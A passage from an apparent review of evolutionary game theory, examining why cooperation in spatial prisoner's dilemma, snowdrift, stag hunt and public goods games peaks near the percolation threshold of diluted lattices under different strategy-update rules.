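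Vacancies make groups smaller and unequal in size, and leave some players in more groups than others. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, varied these two kinds of inequality separately while keeping the averages the same. When only group sizes differed, cooperators gathered in small groups and defectors in large ones, and cooperation was higher than with equal groups at low synergy factors but lower at high ones. When only the number of groups per player differed, cooperation was higher than with unequal group sizes at every synergy factor they tried. Their networks had a few very large groups or very well-connected players. A thinned lattice has neither, so the effects there are probably weaker.

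For now, two-player games are the best substitute for the missing control. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs between two players do not depend on who else is present, yet cooperation also peaks close to the threshold when temptation is strong. A peak therefore does not require shrinking groups, although they may raise or move it. Wang and colleagues cite results from both kinds of game to support their general claim.

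At the square-lattice peak, groups average 3.5 members, which is 70 per cent of their full size. If cooperation always peaked at 3.5 members, the peak on the triangular lattice, where full groups have seven, would be at a density of 0.41. If it always peaked at 70 per cent of full size, the peak would be at 0.65. The actual peak is at 0.55, closer to the percolation threshold of 0.5 than to either prediction. This favours connections over group size as the explanation, but the comparison covers only two lattices, and another rule based on group size might fit both.

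### Group size without a network

Models of mixed populations show what density does through group size when no lattice exists to percolate. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, let groups form at random from a population that fills only part of its habitat. Each group has room for N members, and a place stays empty with probability z, the vacant share of the habitat. In a group of S members, a player's own contribution brings it r/S − 1 after the cost. Averaging over all group sizes, with groups of one paying nothing, gives the difference between the average incomes of defectors and cooperators:

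F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N) × (1 − z^N)/(1 − z)

Defectors do better than cooperators when F is positive and worse when it is negative. According to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, defectors earn more on average at every density if r is below 2. If r is between 2 and N, cooperators do better below a single critical density. For N = 5 and r = 4, the formula gives a critical density of about 0.80.

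Although defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, cooperators can have the higher average income across all groups, an example of Simpson's paradox. In a mixed population, average income determines which strategy spreads, because offspring also compete with players from outside their parents' group. On a lattice, players copy neighbours with whom they share groups, so the defectors' lead within those groups still helps defection spread.

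With r = 4, then, cooperators would eventually displace defectors in a mixed population at any fixed density below 0.80, as long as some groups formed. Group size alone does not explain why cooperation falls at low densities on the square lattice. This suggests that group size may help explain the decline above the peak density, but that the decline below it depends on the network.

In Hauert and colleagues' model, population density changes with players' incomes. Income from the game adds to a player's birth rate, and births need vacant space. When defectors spread, incomes fall, the population thins out and groups become smaller, which favours cooperators. As cooperators spread, the population and its groups grow, which favours defectors again. This feedback can keep both strategies in the population. With room for eight players in each group (N = 8) and a multiplication factor of r = 4,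 for example, cooperators and defectors earn the same when 48 per cent of the habitat is occupied and groups have about four members on average.

The outcome depends on r and on whether individuals can replace themselves without income from the game. For N = 8, a baseline birth rate of 1 and a death rate of 0.8, Hauert and colleagues found that only defectors survived when r was below 2.55, both strategies survived between 2.55 and 7.10, and only cooperators survived above 7.10. With a death rate of 1.2, the population could not survive without cooperators. It generally died out when r was below 2.37. The two strategies could coexist after shrinking oscillations when r was between 2.37 and 3.52, and without oscillating between 3.52 and 6.53. Above 6.53, cooperators displaced defectors. Even then, a population that started out too sparse died out, because cooperators met too rarely to earn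 what they needed.

*Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026) applies the same payoff rule to networks. In all these ecological models, density results from how players behave, whereas in the percolation studies researchers set it in advance.

In *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, Károlyi and Scheuring (2024) studied a game in which density matters for another reason. Everyone in a group of up to N players receives a benefit of 1 if at least k members cooperate, and nothing otherwise. Players do not divide this benefit, so smaller groups do not increase anyone's share. Cooperators pay a cost c in either case. The population is again fully mixed, and its density depends only on the death rate, not on the players' strategies.

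In this game an empty place has the same effect as a defector, since neither contributes towards the threshold. What matters is x, the share of all places that cooperators occupy. A cooperator makes a difference only when exactly k − 1 of the other N − 1 places hold cooperators, so cooperators gain on defectors when the probability of that is greater than c. For N = 8, k = 4 and c = 0.2, a case that Károlyi and Scheuring simulated, the condition is

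35 × x³ × (1 − x)⁴ > 0.2

Cooperators increase until they occupy about 59 per cent of the places, if they start with more than about 27 per cent and the population is dense enough.

| Density | Cooperators per place | Cooperation level, f_C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

As density falls from 1 to 0.59, the cooperation level rises to 100 per cent because there are fewer defectors, not because there are more cooperators. Below a density of 0.27, cooperators can never occupy enough places and suddenly die out. Károlyi and Scheuring's simulations, with 5,000 places, closely matched these predictions. If one cooperator is enough to produce the benefit, the cooperation level stays at 100 per cent however sparse the population becomes.

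Cooperation can therefore peak at intermediate densities in a population with no network and no percolation threshold. Cooperators take over at a density of 0.59 in this example, which matches the site percolation threshold of the square lattice only by coincidence. If the cost of cooperating were 0.1 instead of 0.2, they would take over at 0.70.

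## Why would cooperation peak near the percolation threshold?

Wang and colleagues explain the peak as a compromise between enough connections for cooperation to spread and enough vacancies to hold back defectors. For this to be right, defectors must win in very small clusters and cooperators must recover in larger ones. The thin connections typical of the threshold must also hold back defectors more than cooperators, and crowding must remove this protection. Wang and colleagues add that the cooperators must themselves form a cluster that spans the lattice, but this claim has the weakest support.

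### Pairs and trios

On a nearly empty lattice, f_C falls at the same rate whatever the temptation, and a short calculation gives the rate. On the square lattice, the share of players with no neighbours, (1 − ρ)⁴, is about 1 − 4ρ when ρ is small, and half of these players cooperate. Nearly all the others, a share of about 4ρ, are in isolated pairs. If every mixed pair ends as two defectors, only the quarter of pairs that start as two cooperators still cooperate in the end, and

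f_C ≈ ½ × (1 − 4ρ) + ¼ × 4ρ = ½ − ρ

The temptation b does not appear in the result. It would matter only if the cooperator in a mixed pair sometimes prevailed, which can happen when there is noise. At the noise level Leivas and colleagues used, the cooperator prevails in about 4 of every 100,000 mixed pairs. At the higher noise level Wang and colleagues used, f_C falls by 0.85ρ when b = 1.01 and by 0.89ρ when b = 1.15, a difference too small to see on a graph.

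On a lattice where each place has k neighbours, the same steps give ½ − kρ/4. The triangular and cubic lattices both have k = 6, so the early decline should be equally steep on both, although their percolation thresholds differ by almost 0.2.

Wang and colleagues, however, found no initial decline when they let players in the public goods game copy anyone in their groups. Each player could then copy up to twelve others, so the calculation predicts a decline about three times as steep. The decline may have ended below the lowest density they simulated.

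Cooperators do no better in trios than in pairs. Three connected players on a square lattice always form a chain, because the lattice has no triangles. The chain has eight equally likely starting patterns. One is all cooperators. In two others, a defector sits at one end next to two cooperators. The middle cooperator earns 1 and the defector earns b, so the cooperators have less than an even chance of taking over. The other five patterns nearly always end in defection. Cooperators therefore take over between an eighth and a quarter of trios. Trios are the smallest clusters in which the gap between b and 1 affects the outcome.

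If a quarter of the players in every cluster ended up cooperating, f_C would be ¼ + ¼(1 − ρ)⁴. This is 0.41 at a density of 0.1 and 0.35 at 0.2, and it falls towards 0.25 as the lattice fills, so a peak can appear only if cooperators do better in larger clusters.

### Why larger clusters help

Leivas and colleagues tested this by recording which strategy won in each cluster on the square lattice under the Fermi rule. They pooled the data on clusters from all the densities they studied and left spanning clusters out of the larger size class.

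| Temptation (b) | Clusters of 3–100 players won by cooperators | Larger clusters won by cooperators | Larger clusters won by defectors | Larger clusters where both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 34% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 1.02 | 30% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 1.03 | 27% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.04 | 23% | 86% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 1.05 | 20% | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| 1.06 | 17% | 26% | 43% | 31% |

They also followed individual clusters over time at b = 1.01. Defectors came to dominate the examples with 13 to 38 players, and cooperators came to dominate those with 134 to 682.

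Cooperators lose ground at the start, when the strategies are randomly mixed. They can recover if a compact group of them survives, and a larger cluster has more places where that can happen. Cooperators win 34 per cent of small clusters at b = 1.01. As a rough illustration, if a large cluster were equivalent to ten small ones, and one surviving group were enough to convert all ten, cooperators would win 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or 98 per cent, of large clusters. The observed figure is also 98 per cent, but the match is partly luck because the number ten is arbitrary.

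At b = 1.06 the same calculation gives 85 per cent, but cooperators won only 26 per cent. Apparently, groups that survive the start often fail to spread when temptation is strong. Cluster size therefore helps cooperators least at the temptations where the peak lies closest to the threshold.

The table counts each cluster once, so a cluster of three players has as much weight as a cluster of 100. It also combines all densities, so it cannot show whether clusters of the same size fare differently on sparse and crowded lattices.

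Large clusters form well before one spans the lattice. At a density of 0.53, the largest cluster in Leivas and colleagues' simulations had about 700 players, far more than cooperators need at b = 1.01. The exact exponents for two-dimensional lattices imply that, close to the threshold, halving the remaining distance to it makes the average player's cluster about five times as large. This fits Leivas and colleagues' finding that f_C already rises between densities of 0.3 and 0.59, below the threshold.

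### Thin connections between clusters

Peng and Li (2021), in *Organization of cooperation in fractal structures*, propose that cooperation is more common near the threshold than on a full lattice because of how the parts of a cluster connect. Cluster size does not explain the difference, since all players on a full lattice belong to one cluster. They consider a compact group of cooperators and a compact group of defectors, joined only through one player who has a neighbour in each group.

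Suppose that this player, the bridge, is a defector. It earns b from its cooperating neighbour. That neighbour has m cooperating neighbours in its own group and earns m. Under the Fermi rule with noise 0.1, defection crosses into the cooperative group with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(m − b)/0.1])

With b = 1.05 and m = 3, this is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, whereas the cooperator is almost certain to convert the bridge when it tries.

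Once the bridge cooperates, it earns 1 from the cooperative group, and its defecting neighbour earns b from it. Cooperation crosses into the defecting group with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(b − 1)/0.1])

which is 0.38. If the attempt fails and the bridge turns back to defection, the cooperative group can convert it again and make another attempt. Defectors are almost never able to cross in the other direction.

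The size of this advantage depends on the noise and on how well connected the cooperator next to the bridge is. The table extends the example to other values of m and to the noise of 0.4 used by Wang and colleagues, with b still at 1.05.

| Cooperating neighbours in its own group (m) | Defection crosses, noise 0.1 | Defection crosses, noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0000000034 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.00007 | 0.09 |
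| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Cooperation crosses with probability 0.38 at a noise of 0.1 and 0.47 at 0.4, for any m. With m = 3, cooperation is therefore about 100 million times as likely to cross as defection at the lower noise, but only about 60 times as likely at the higher one. With m = 1, defection is more likely to cross. This agrees with Szabó and colleagues' explanation that cooperators die out on a simple chain because a cooperator at the border always earns less than the defector it faces.

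On a square lattice, m = 3 is the best case, because a player has four neighbours and one of them is the bridge. At the site threshold, the other three places are all occupied only 21 per cent of the time. Even if cooperation crosses the bridge, the newly converted player may soon switch back, because it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while each defector next to it earns at least b.

Peng and Li simulated the prisoner's dilemma on two kinds of network with thin connections. They built the first from a single link by repeatedly replacing every link with a diamond, in which two new players are each linked to both ends of the old link. After seven rounds it had 10,924 players. Nearly all of them cooperated at b = 1.05, although cooperators die out on a full square lattice at the same temptation and noise. As the bridge example predicts, the cooperation level rose in jumps, and each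 jump occurred when cooperators converted a whole cluster of defectors. This pattern also makes the simulations slow, and some runs ended before they had settled.

This network has a few players with very many neighbours, who could be the real cause of the peak in cooperation. Peng and Li therefore also used a square lattice of 10,000 players and removed links at random, which creates no such players. Cooperation peaked when they kept half of the links or slightly more, at or just above the bond threshold of 0.5.

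This result helps to separate the effect of percolation from that of the number of neighbours. When half of the links remain, players have an average of 2 neighbours. At the peaks on lattices with vacancies, they have an average of about 2.5 in the public goods game and 2.4 in the prisoner's dilemma with strong temptation. If the average number of neighbours determined the peak, cooperation would have peaked when about 60 per cent of the links remained.

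Peng and Li also ran the model with a rule that players never copy anyone who earns less than they do. The peak disappeared, and cooperation declined steadily as more links remained. In the bridge example, the chance that cooperation crosses falls from 0.38 to zero under this rule, because the cooperating bridge always earns less than its defecting neighbour. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but the rule also changes behaviour elsewhere on the lattice. Even with the rule, cooperation was more common on the thinned lattice than on the full one, so thin connections cannot be the only reason that thinning helps.

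### Are thin connections most common at the threshold?

In *Bridges in the random-cluster model*, Elçi, Weigel and Fytas (2015) studied bridges, which are links whose removal would split a cluster in two. At the bond threshold of the square lattice, half of the remaining links are bridges. However, bridges are most numerous when 41 per cent of the links remain, well below the threshold. If cooperation depended only on the number of bridges, it should peak there.

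Most of these links may not matter much, since a link that attaches one player to a cluster is counted the same as one that joins two large groups. Elçi and colleagues also measured how many pairs of adjacent places stay connected only because of a given link. The average of this measure, which they call the bridge load, was highest at the threshold. So critical links are most numerous at 41 per cent, but the cluster structure depends on them most at 50 per cent, where Peng and Li found the cooperation peak.

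These figures apply to removing links and would differ on a lattice with vacancies, but the general structure should be similar. In *Correlated Percolation*, Coniglio and Fierro (2016) describe large clusters near the threshold as "blobs" joined by single links. Any two players in the same blob have more than one route between them.

A blob can be a long ring of players, which is not a good refuge for cooperators. Each player in a ring has only two neighbours, so a cooperator facing a defector has at most one cooperating neighbour, which gives defectors the advantage. Cooperators need densely connected groups with thin links between them. Peng and Li make the same point about random networks at their threshold, which have thin links but no compact groups. They also find that cooperation is higher than on a full lattice over a wide range of link densities, so the network does not have to be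 exactly at its threshold.

### What crowding changes

As a lattice fills, defectors can reach cooperators from more sides. In the bridge example the defector touched one cooperator. Suppose instead that it touches two or three, while the cooperator it might convert still earns 3. The results for b = 1.05 and noise 0.1 are as follows.

| Cooperators the defector touches | Its income | Chance of converting a cooperator who earns 3 |
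|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.0000000034 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 0.82 |

A defector needs at least three neighbours to reach the last row. At a density of 0.62, 51 per cent of players have that many, compared with 82 per cent at 0.80 and 99 per cent at 0.95.

Crowding gives cooperators more neighbours as well. Each additional cooperating neighbour adds 1 to a cooperator's income and b to a defector's, so the defector gains slightly more. On a full lattice, a defector facing a straight row of cooperators touches only one of them and has almost no chance of spreading, while a defector in a notch touches three. Crowding therefore harms cooperators mainly where borders are ragged, which helps to explain why some cooperation can survive on a full lattice when temptation is low.

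*Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2015) gives an extreme example of defectors splitting cooperators up without eliminating them. On a full 99 × 99 lattice, a single defector in the middle of the cooperators was enough to produce a net of defectors that divided them into many small clusters. The temptation was between 4/3 and 3/2, much higher than cooperators can withstand on this lattice under the Fermi rule, so the paper probably used a different copying rule.

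### Do the cooperators themselves have to span the lattice?

Wang and colleagues argue that the best density is slightly above the threshold because only some of the players cooperate. If the cooperators need a spanning cluster of their own, the population has to be a little denser to make up for the defectors.

Taken literally, this condition is hard to meet. Cooperators placed at random would have to occupy 59.3 per cent of all places to span a square lattice. At a player density of 0.62, 96 per cent of the players would have to cooperate.

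In practice the condition is less strict, because cooperators are not placed at random. Coniglio and Fierro discuss clusters in the Ising model, a model of magnetism in which neighbouring places tend to be in the same state. In two dimensions, one state can begin to span the lattice when it occupies only half of the places. Cooperators also cluster, although the vacancies around them remain random.

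A more direct calculation uses the clusters of players, the largest of which held 92 per cent of the players at a density of 0.62. If cooperators took over all of that cluster and a third of the players outside it, f_C would be about 0.95. The cooperators would then span the lattice, even though f_C would be just below 96 per cent. But they would span it because they had taken over the largest cluster, so spanning would be a result of their success rather than the cause of it.

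The way the peak moves is stronger evidence against the argument. Leivas and colleagues found that it moved down towards the threshold as temptation increased. If the argument were right, the peak should have moved further above the threshold, because cooperators become rarer as temptation increases and would need a higher density of players to span the lattice.

A peak slightly above the threshold also has a simpler explanation. At the threshold of a very large lattice, the spanning cluster contains only a tiny share of the players. Above the threshold, this share grows extremely fast at first, roughly as (ρ − p_c) to the power 5/36. The largest cluster holds 92 per cent of the players at a density of 0.62, so by this scaling it should already hold more than three-quarters of them at 0.60. A density of 0.60 to 0.62 therefore connects most players while leaving many vacancies, whether or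 not the cooperators span the lattice.

At b = 1.01, cooperators also won 98 per cent of the large clusters that did not span the lattice. In *Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents*, Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon (2014) found that spanning can matter more for defectors. They simulated 1,024 players who made small random moves in continuous space and played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within a certain distance. Cooperation appeared at about the point where the contacts among all players, including defectors, first formed a spanning network.

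Within that network, defectors survived in the long run only if they had a spanning cluster of their own. Isolated groups of defectors eventually disappeared, whatever their size, while compact groups of cooperators could persist. Vainstein and colleagues' players moved and never copied anyone who earned less, so the finding may not apply to fixed players under the Fermi rule.

A spanning cluster of players could still matter because, above the threshold, one surviving group of cooperators can in principle spread through it to almost everyone. Below the threshold, cooperators cannot reach the separate clusters that defectors have taken over.

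It is hard to tell whether cooperation depends on a spanning cluster or only on large, loosely joined ones, because both appear at almost the same density. Li and colleagues note that very large clusters are exponentially rare below the threshold. *Percolation and Dissolution of Borromean Networks* (2022) reports that the second-largest cluster on a square lattice is largest at a density close to 0.593, so large clusters that do not span the lattice are also most prominent there.

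None of these studies ran it, but a simulation could separate the two explanations by dividing the lattice into blocks of 50 × 50 places, with empty rows and columns between them. No cluster could then span the lattice, but clusters of more than 1,000 players could still form. At b = 1.01, Leivas and colleagues' cluster counts suggest that cooperation would still be high near a density of 0.6. At b = 1.06, the outcome is much harder to predict, because cooperators won only a quarter of the large non-spanning clusters.

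## Does the peak depend on how players change their strategies?

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation peaks close to the percolation threshold when players copy their neighbours and occasionally switch to a strategy that earns less. The Fermi rule, which produced the peaks near 0.6, allows both. If players always copy the best earner they can see, the peak can lie at a density of 0.95. The peak lies at about 0.85 if they copy a random neighbour only when it earns more, and there is no peak if they copy nobody.

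### Always copying the best earner

Under the imitate-the-best rule, each player compares its income with that of all its neighbours and copies the highest earner. Vainstein and Arenzon (2001), in *Disordered Environments in Spatial Games*, applied this rule to the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice of 100 × 100 places. All players updated their strategies at the same time, half of them started as cooperators, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

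Only the ranking of incomes matters under this rule, so most changes in the temptation, b, have no effect. Between b = 1 and b = 2, the ranking changes only at 4/3 and 3/2. Above 4/3, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3b, which is more than the 4 earned by a cooperator with four. Above 3/2, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2b, which is more than the 3 earned by a cooperator with three.

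When b is below 4/3, cooperators do best on a full lattice. When b is above 3/2, they do best on an almost empty one, where defectors have nobody to exploit. Between 4/3 and 3/2, both strategies survive on a full lattice, and cooperation peaks at a density of about 0.95.

In this middle range, f_C falls from 0.5 as the first pairs of players form. *Spatial social dilemmas* (Vainstein and Arenzon, 2014) reports that it begins to rise again at around the percolation threshold. It peaks at about 0.54, at a density of 0.95, and then drops sharply. The peak is almost 40 per cent higher than the level on a full lattice, which must therefore be about 0.39, but only slightly above the 0.5 of an almost empty lattice.

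### How vacancies hold a border in place

Vainstein and Arenzon's explanation is that vacancies hold the borders between cooperators and defectors in place. On a full lattice with b = 1.4, groups of cooperators grow along their flat edges. A cooperator on such an edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it earns 1.4 and so switches. But as the groups close in on the defectors, some defectors come to have three cooperating neighbours. These defectors earn 4.2, more than any cooperator can, so all their neighbours switch to defection and the borders keep moving indefinitely.

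Vacancies can stop this movement, as in the following invented patch, treated as if nothing lay beyond its edges:

```
C  C  ·  D  D
C  C  C  D  D
C  C  ·  D  D
```

The cooperator in the gap has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1. It can see a cooperator who earns 4, so it keeps cooperating. The defector to its right earns 1.4, more than anyone it can see, so it keeps defecting. Neither side can advance. If cooperators filled the two vacancies, the cooperator in the gap would earn 3 and the defector would switch to cooperating.

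Pinned borders help cooperators by keeping their groups from growing into each other and trapping defectors between them. But they also stop cooperators from regaining what they lost in the first rounds, which may be why cooperation is lower on sparser lattices, where vacancies pin the borders early.

To test the explanation, Vainstein and Arenzon measured persistence, the share of players who have never changed their strategy. At densities below 0.95, persistence fell at first and then levelled off. Most of the players who never switched belonged to the spanning cluster, so they were not just isolated players with nobody to copy. As the density ρ approached 0.95, the final level shrank roughly as (0.95 − ρ) to the power 2.2, so halving the distance to 0.95 cut it by a factor of about 4.6. Above 0.95, everyone in the spanning cluster eventually switched.

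The share of players still changing strategy late in the run also jumped at a density of about 0.95. Cooperation therefore peaks where the borders start to move, which is good evidence for pinning. A spanning cluster forms at a density of 0.59, so its formation cannot explain a change at 0.95.

### The same rule in other games

In their later study, Vainstein and Arenzon mapped the outcomes of this rule for a wide range of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games. They kept R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T and S, the payoffs when a defector meets a cooperator. A defector with j cooperating neighbours earns jT. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours and e vacancies around it earns

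m + (4 − m − e) × S

The outcome can change only at payoffs where two such incomes are equal. With T = 1.4, this happens on a full lattice at seven values of S between −0.3 and 0.7. Vacancies make more neighbourhoods possible, which adds five more values: 0.2, 7/15, 0.8, 0.9 and 14/15.

None of these values lies between −0.2 and 2/15. Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2008) found in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* that the density curves are identical for all values of S in this interval, which includes the weak prisoner's dilemma (S = 0). The peak near 0.95 should therefore also appear in a strict prisoner's dilemma with S as low as −0.2, and in a snowdrift game with S up to 0.13.

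When S is higher, the best density is lower. In a randomly mixed population with T = 1.4, the share of cooperators would be S / (S + 0.4), or two-thirds at S = 0.8. For large S, Vainstein and Arenzon found that cooperators did better than this at intermediate densities, such as 0.5 and 0.7, but worse on sparse or crowded lattices. At S = 0.8, a cooperator still earns something from a defector, and cooperators form branches and checkerboards instead of compact groups. Vainstein and Arenzon do not give a precise best density for the snowdrift game, and their two examples lie on either side of the percolation threshold.

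Below the threshold, some cooperators survive even at payoffs where none survive on a full lattice, because each small cluster develops separately and some begin with enough cooperators in the right places to win.

Sicardi and colleagues also tried the stag hunt, with T = 0.9 and several negative values of S. When players could not move, f_C fell steadily as density rose if S was very low, but neither rose nor fell steadily if S was closer to zero. But Wang and colleagues found that under the Fermi rule, the whole population cooperated at any density above the threshold.

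### Making the best-earner rule slightly random

Wang and colleagues compared the imitate-the-best rule with a version in which players sometimes made an "irrational" choice not to follow their best neighbour. Players updated one at a time in both versions. The lattice froze under the strict rule, but a small chance of irrational choices prevented this. With that small chance, at densities above 0.2, the result did not depend on the starting pattern, and cooperation peaked at a consistent intermediate density.

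Wang and colleagues describe the chance only as small and do not state the density at which this peak occurs. Leivas and colleagues treat it as another example of a peak near the percolation threshold. The comparison shows that some kind of randomness matters, but it doesn't show whether what matters is that players sometimes miss a chance to copy a better earner or that they sometimes copy a worse one.

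### Copying only those who earn more

The replicator rule includes the first kind of randomness but not the second. A player picks one of its four neighbouring places at random. If the neighbour there earned more, the player copies it with a probability equal to the difference in income divided by 4b, the largest possible difference in the weak prisoner's dilemma. If b = 1.05, the player has a probability of 0.24 of copying a neighbour that earned one unit more. If the neighbour earned the same or less, the player never copies it.

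Under this rule, cooperation peaked at a density of about 0.85 for every temptation value Leivas and colleagues tried. They had expected the rule to behave like the Fermi rule, because both involve chance.

The patch with two vacancies helps explain why. Suppose again that b is 1.05. The defector to the right of the gap earns 1.05, and the only cooperator it can copy earns 1, so under the replicator rule it will never switch. The cooperator in the gap may occasionally copy the defector, but it will probably soon switch back, because it then faces a cooperator who earns 3. Under the Fermi rule with a noise of 0.1, the defector would copy the cooperator in the gap with probability 0.38, and cooperation could spread to the other side.

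Such structures need few vacancies. At a density of 0.95, only 1.4 per cent of players have two or more vacancies next to them, compared with 11 per cent at 0.85 and 49 per cent at 0.62. Defectors can also take the place of the vacancies beside the cooperator, since the cooperator gets no payoff from either.

Leivas and colleagues found further signs of freezing at a density of 0.75. With a temptation of b = 1.03, about 60 per cent of players cooperated under either rule, but the replicator rule preserved much of the starting pattern. At temptations of 1.01, 1.03 and 1.05, at least 20 per cent of players never changed strategy under the replicator rule, while almost all did under the Fermi rule.

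Leivas and colleagues also counted defectors with exactly one cooperating neighbour. Under the replicator rule, the share of defectors in this position was highest at about the density where cooperation peaked, and it hardly depended on b. They take this as a sign that the frozen structures cause the peak. These structures protect defectors, yet they are most common where cooperation is highest. A possible reason is that the count is a share of defectors, and where cooperators have won most of the lattice, the protected defectors are the ones left.

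The count is also imperfect because it ignores the cooperator's income. A defector facing a flat edge of cooperators has one cooperating neighbour too, but that neighbour earns 3 and can convert the defector. The experiments in which Leivas and colleagues disturbed the frozen state are better evidence.

### Three ways to unfreeze the lattice

In the first experiment, Leivas and colleagues let the population settle under the replicator rule, switched to the Fermi rule for 0.5, 1, 5 or 10 per cent of all rounds, and then switched back. When the Fermi period was longer and temptation was low, a second peak appeared near the percolation threshold. At densities above 0.85, cooperation returned to its earlier level unless one strategy had died out in the meantime. Switching temporarily to the replicator rule in the middle of a Fermi run made no lasting difference.

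The replicator rule can therefore leave the lattice in several frozen states, including the one below 0.85. But the spells were not necessarily brief, because the runs lasted between 10,000 and a million rounds, and 10 per cent of a run is at least 1,000 rounds. At a density of 0.75 and b = 1.03, the Fermi rule came close to its final state in about 800 rounds. The second peak may therefore be the Fermi peak, which the replicator rule then preserved.

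The second experiment avoids this problem because it does not use the Fermi rule. Players followed the replicator rule, but whenever it left their strategy unchanged, they switched anyway with probability 0.08. Cooperation then peaked near the percolation threshold. This is the most direct evidence that switches without a gain in income restore the peak, although 8 per cent is a lot of random switching and the experiment tested no other probability.

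In the third experiment, each player also played against itself, which adds 1 to a cooperator's income and nothing to a defector's. The cooperator in the gap then earns 2. At b = 1.05, if the defector beside it compares their incomes, it copies the cooperator with probability 0.30. The frozen structure can now break up even if no player copies a worse earner, and the peak under the replicator rule is again near the threshold.

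But playing against oneself also makes the dilemma milder. In a chain of two cooperators and one defector, the middle cooperator normally earns 1 and the defector earns b. With the extra game against itself, the middle cooperator earns 2 and can convert the defector. Cooperators can therefore survive in smaller clusters, which is why the best density also fell under the Fermi rule. The shift under the replicator rule could come from the unfreezing, the milder dilemma or both.

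In Peng and Li's test, where no player copied a worse earner, the peak disappeared. In Leivas and colleagues' study, it moved away from the threshold to a density of 0.85. The results may differ because Peng and Li removed links instead of players.

### Choosing without copying

Under myopic updating, players do not look at what their neighbours earn. A player works out what its other strategy would earn if all its neighbours stayed as they are. It then switches with probability

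q = 1 / (1 + exp[(u − u′) / (kK)])

where u is its present income, u′ is what it would earn with the other strategy, and kK is the same noise as in Wang and colleagues' Fermi rule. As *Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (2017) points out, such a player can take up a strategy that none of its neighbours uses, which is impossible under imitation.

Wang and colleagues tested this rule on the square lattice. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell steadily as density rose, whatever the temptation to defect. The payoffs alone explain this, since each additional cooperating neighbour increases the gain from defecting by b − 1. Belonging to a successful group doesn't help a cooperator, because players don't compare their payoffs with each other's.

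However, the decline in cooperation with density can be slight. At b = 1.05 and a noise of 0.4, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours would gain only 0.2 by defecting, so it switches with probability 0.62 when its turn comes. If neighbours' strategies were independent of each other, f_C would fall from 0.50 on an empty lattice to about 0.47 at a density of 0.6 and 0.44 on a full lattice.

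In the snowdrift game, a myopic player does better by cooperating if the share of its neighbours who cooperate is below 1 − c, where c is the cost ratio. Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues (2005), in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, used this condition to show that, in any settled state on a full lattice, the share of cooperators must lie between (1 − c)/(2 − c) and 1/(1 + c) (17 to 56 per cent at c = 0.8). In their simulations, cooperation survived at every cost ratio, whereas in earlier work with copying rules it had died out above a certain ratio.

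A checkerboard of cooperators and defectors satisfies the condition for any c between 0 and 1. Each cooperator has only defecting neighbours and each defector has only cooperating ones, so nobody gains by switching. In *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* (2010), myopic players formed such a pattern in a related game where the best response was always to do the opposite of one's neighbour. Wang and colleagues saw similar ordering on the diluted lattice, but it raised cooperation very little, and cooperation did not clearly peak at any intermediate density.

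In the stag hunt, cooperating has the higher expected payoff at the start of a run if the cost ratio is below 0.5. As density increased, cooperation rose towards 100 per cent at cost ratios below 0.5 and fell towards zero at higher ones. At exactly 0.5, average cooperation stayed at 50 per cent. Sparse lattices contained separate areas of each strategy, while crowded ones eventually adopted one strategy or the other with equal probability. The percolation threshold made no difference in any of these cases. Under the Fermi rule, cooperation had taken over above the percolation threshold, even at cost ratios of 0.6 and 0.7.

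Wang and colleagues conclude that the peak depends on strategies spreading by imitation through a connected network. Their test supports the role of imitation, but is weaker evidence that the network must be connected. When players don't compare incomes, cooperators in clusters lose the advantage of spatial reciprocity at every density, so the peak would probably disappear even if it depended only on small clusters and not on percolation. Mangold and colleagues, whose players learn from their own payoffs instead of copying others, also found that cooperation fell steadily as density rose.

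### The rules compared

All the results in the table are for the square lattice with fixed players, where the site percolation threshold is 0.59.

| Rule | Game | Density at which cooperation is highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | Prisoner's dilemma, b below 4/3 | 1 | Vainstein and Arenzon (2001) |
| Imitate-the-best | Prisoner's dilemma, b from 4/3 to 3/2 | About 0.95 | Vainstein and Arenzon (2001) |
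| Imitate-the-best | Prisoner's dilemma, b above 3/2 | Close to 0 | Vainstein and Arenzon (2001) |
| Imitate-the-best | Snowdrift, T = 1.4, large S | Intermediate, no exact value given | Vainstein and Arenzon (2014) |
| Imitate-the-best | Stag hunt, T = 0.9 | Close to 0 when S is very low | Sicardi and colleagues |
| Imitate-the-best, slightly random | Prisoner's dilemma | Intermediate, no exact value given | Wang and colleagues |
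| Replicator | Prisoner's dilemma | About 0.85 | Leivas and colleagues |
| Replicator, with forced switches | Prisoner's dilemma | Near the threshold | Leivas and colleagues |
| Replicator, with self-play | Prisoner's dilemma | Near the threshold | Leivas and colleagues |
| Fermi | Prisoner's dilemma | Near 0.6 at strong temptation, higher at weak | Leivas and colleagues |
| Fermi | Snowdrift | Intermediate, no exact value given | Wang and colleagues |
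| Fermi | Stag hunt | Anywhere above the threshold | Wang and colleagues |
| Fermi | Public goods | About 0.62 | Wang and colleagues |
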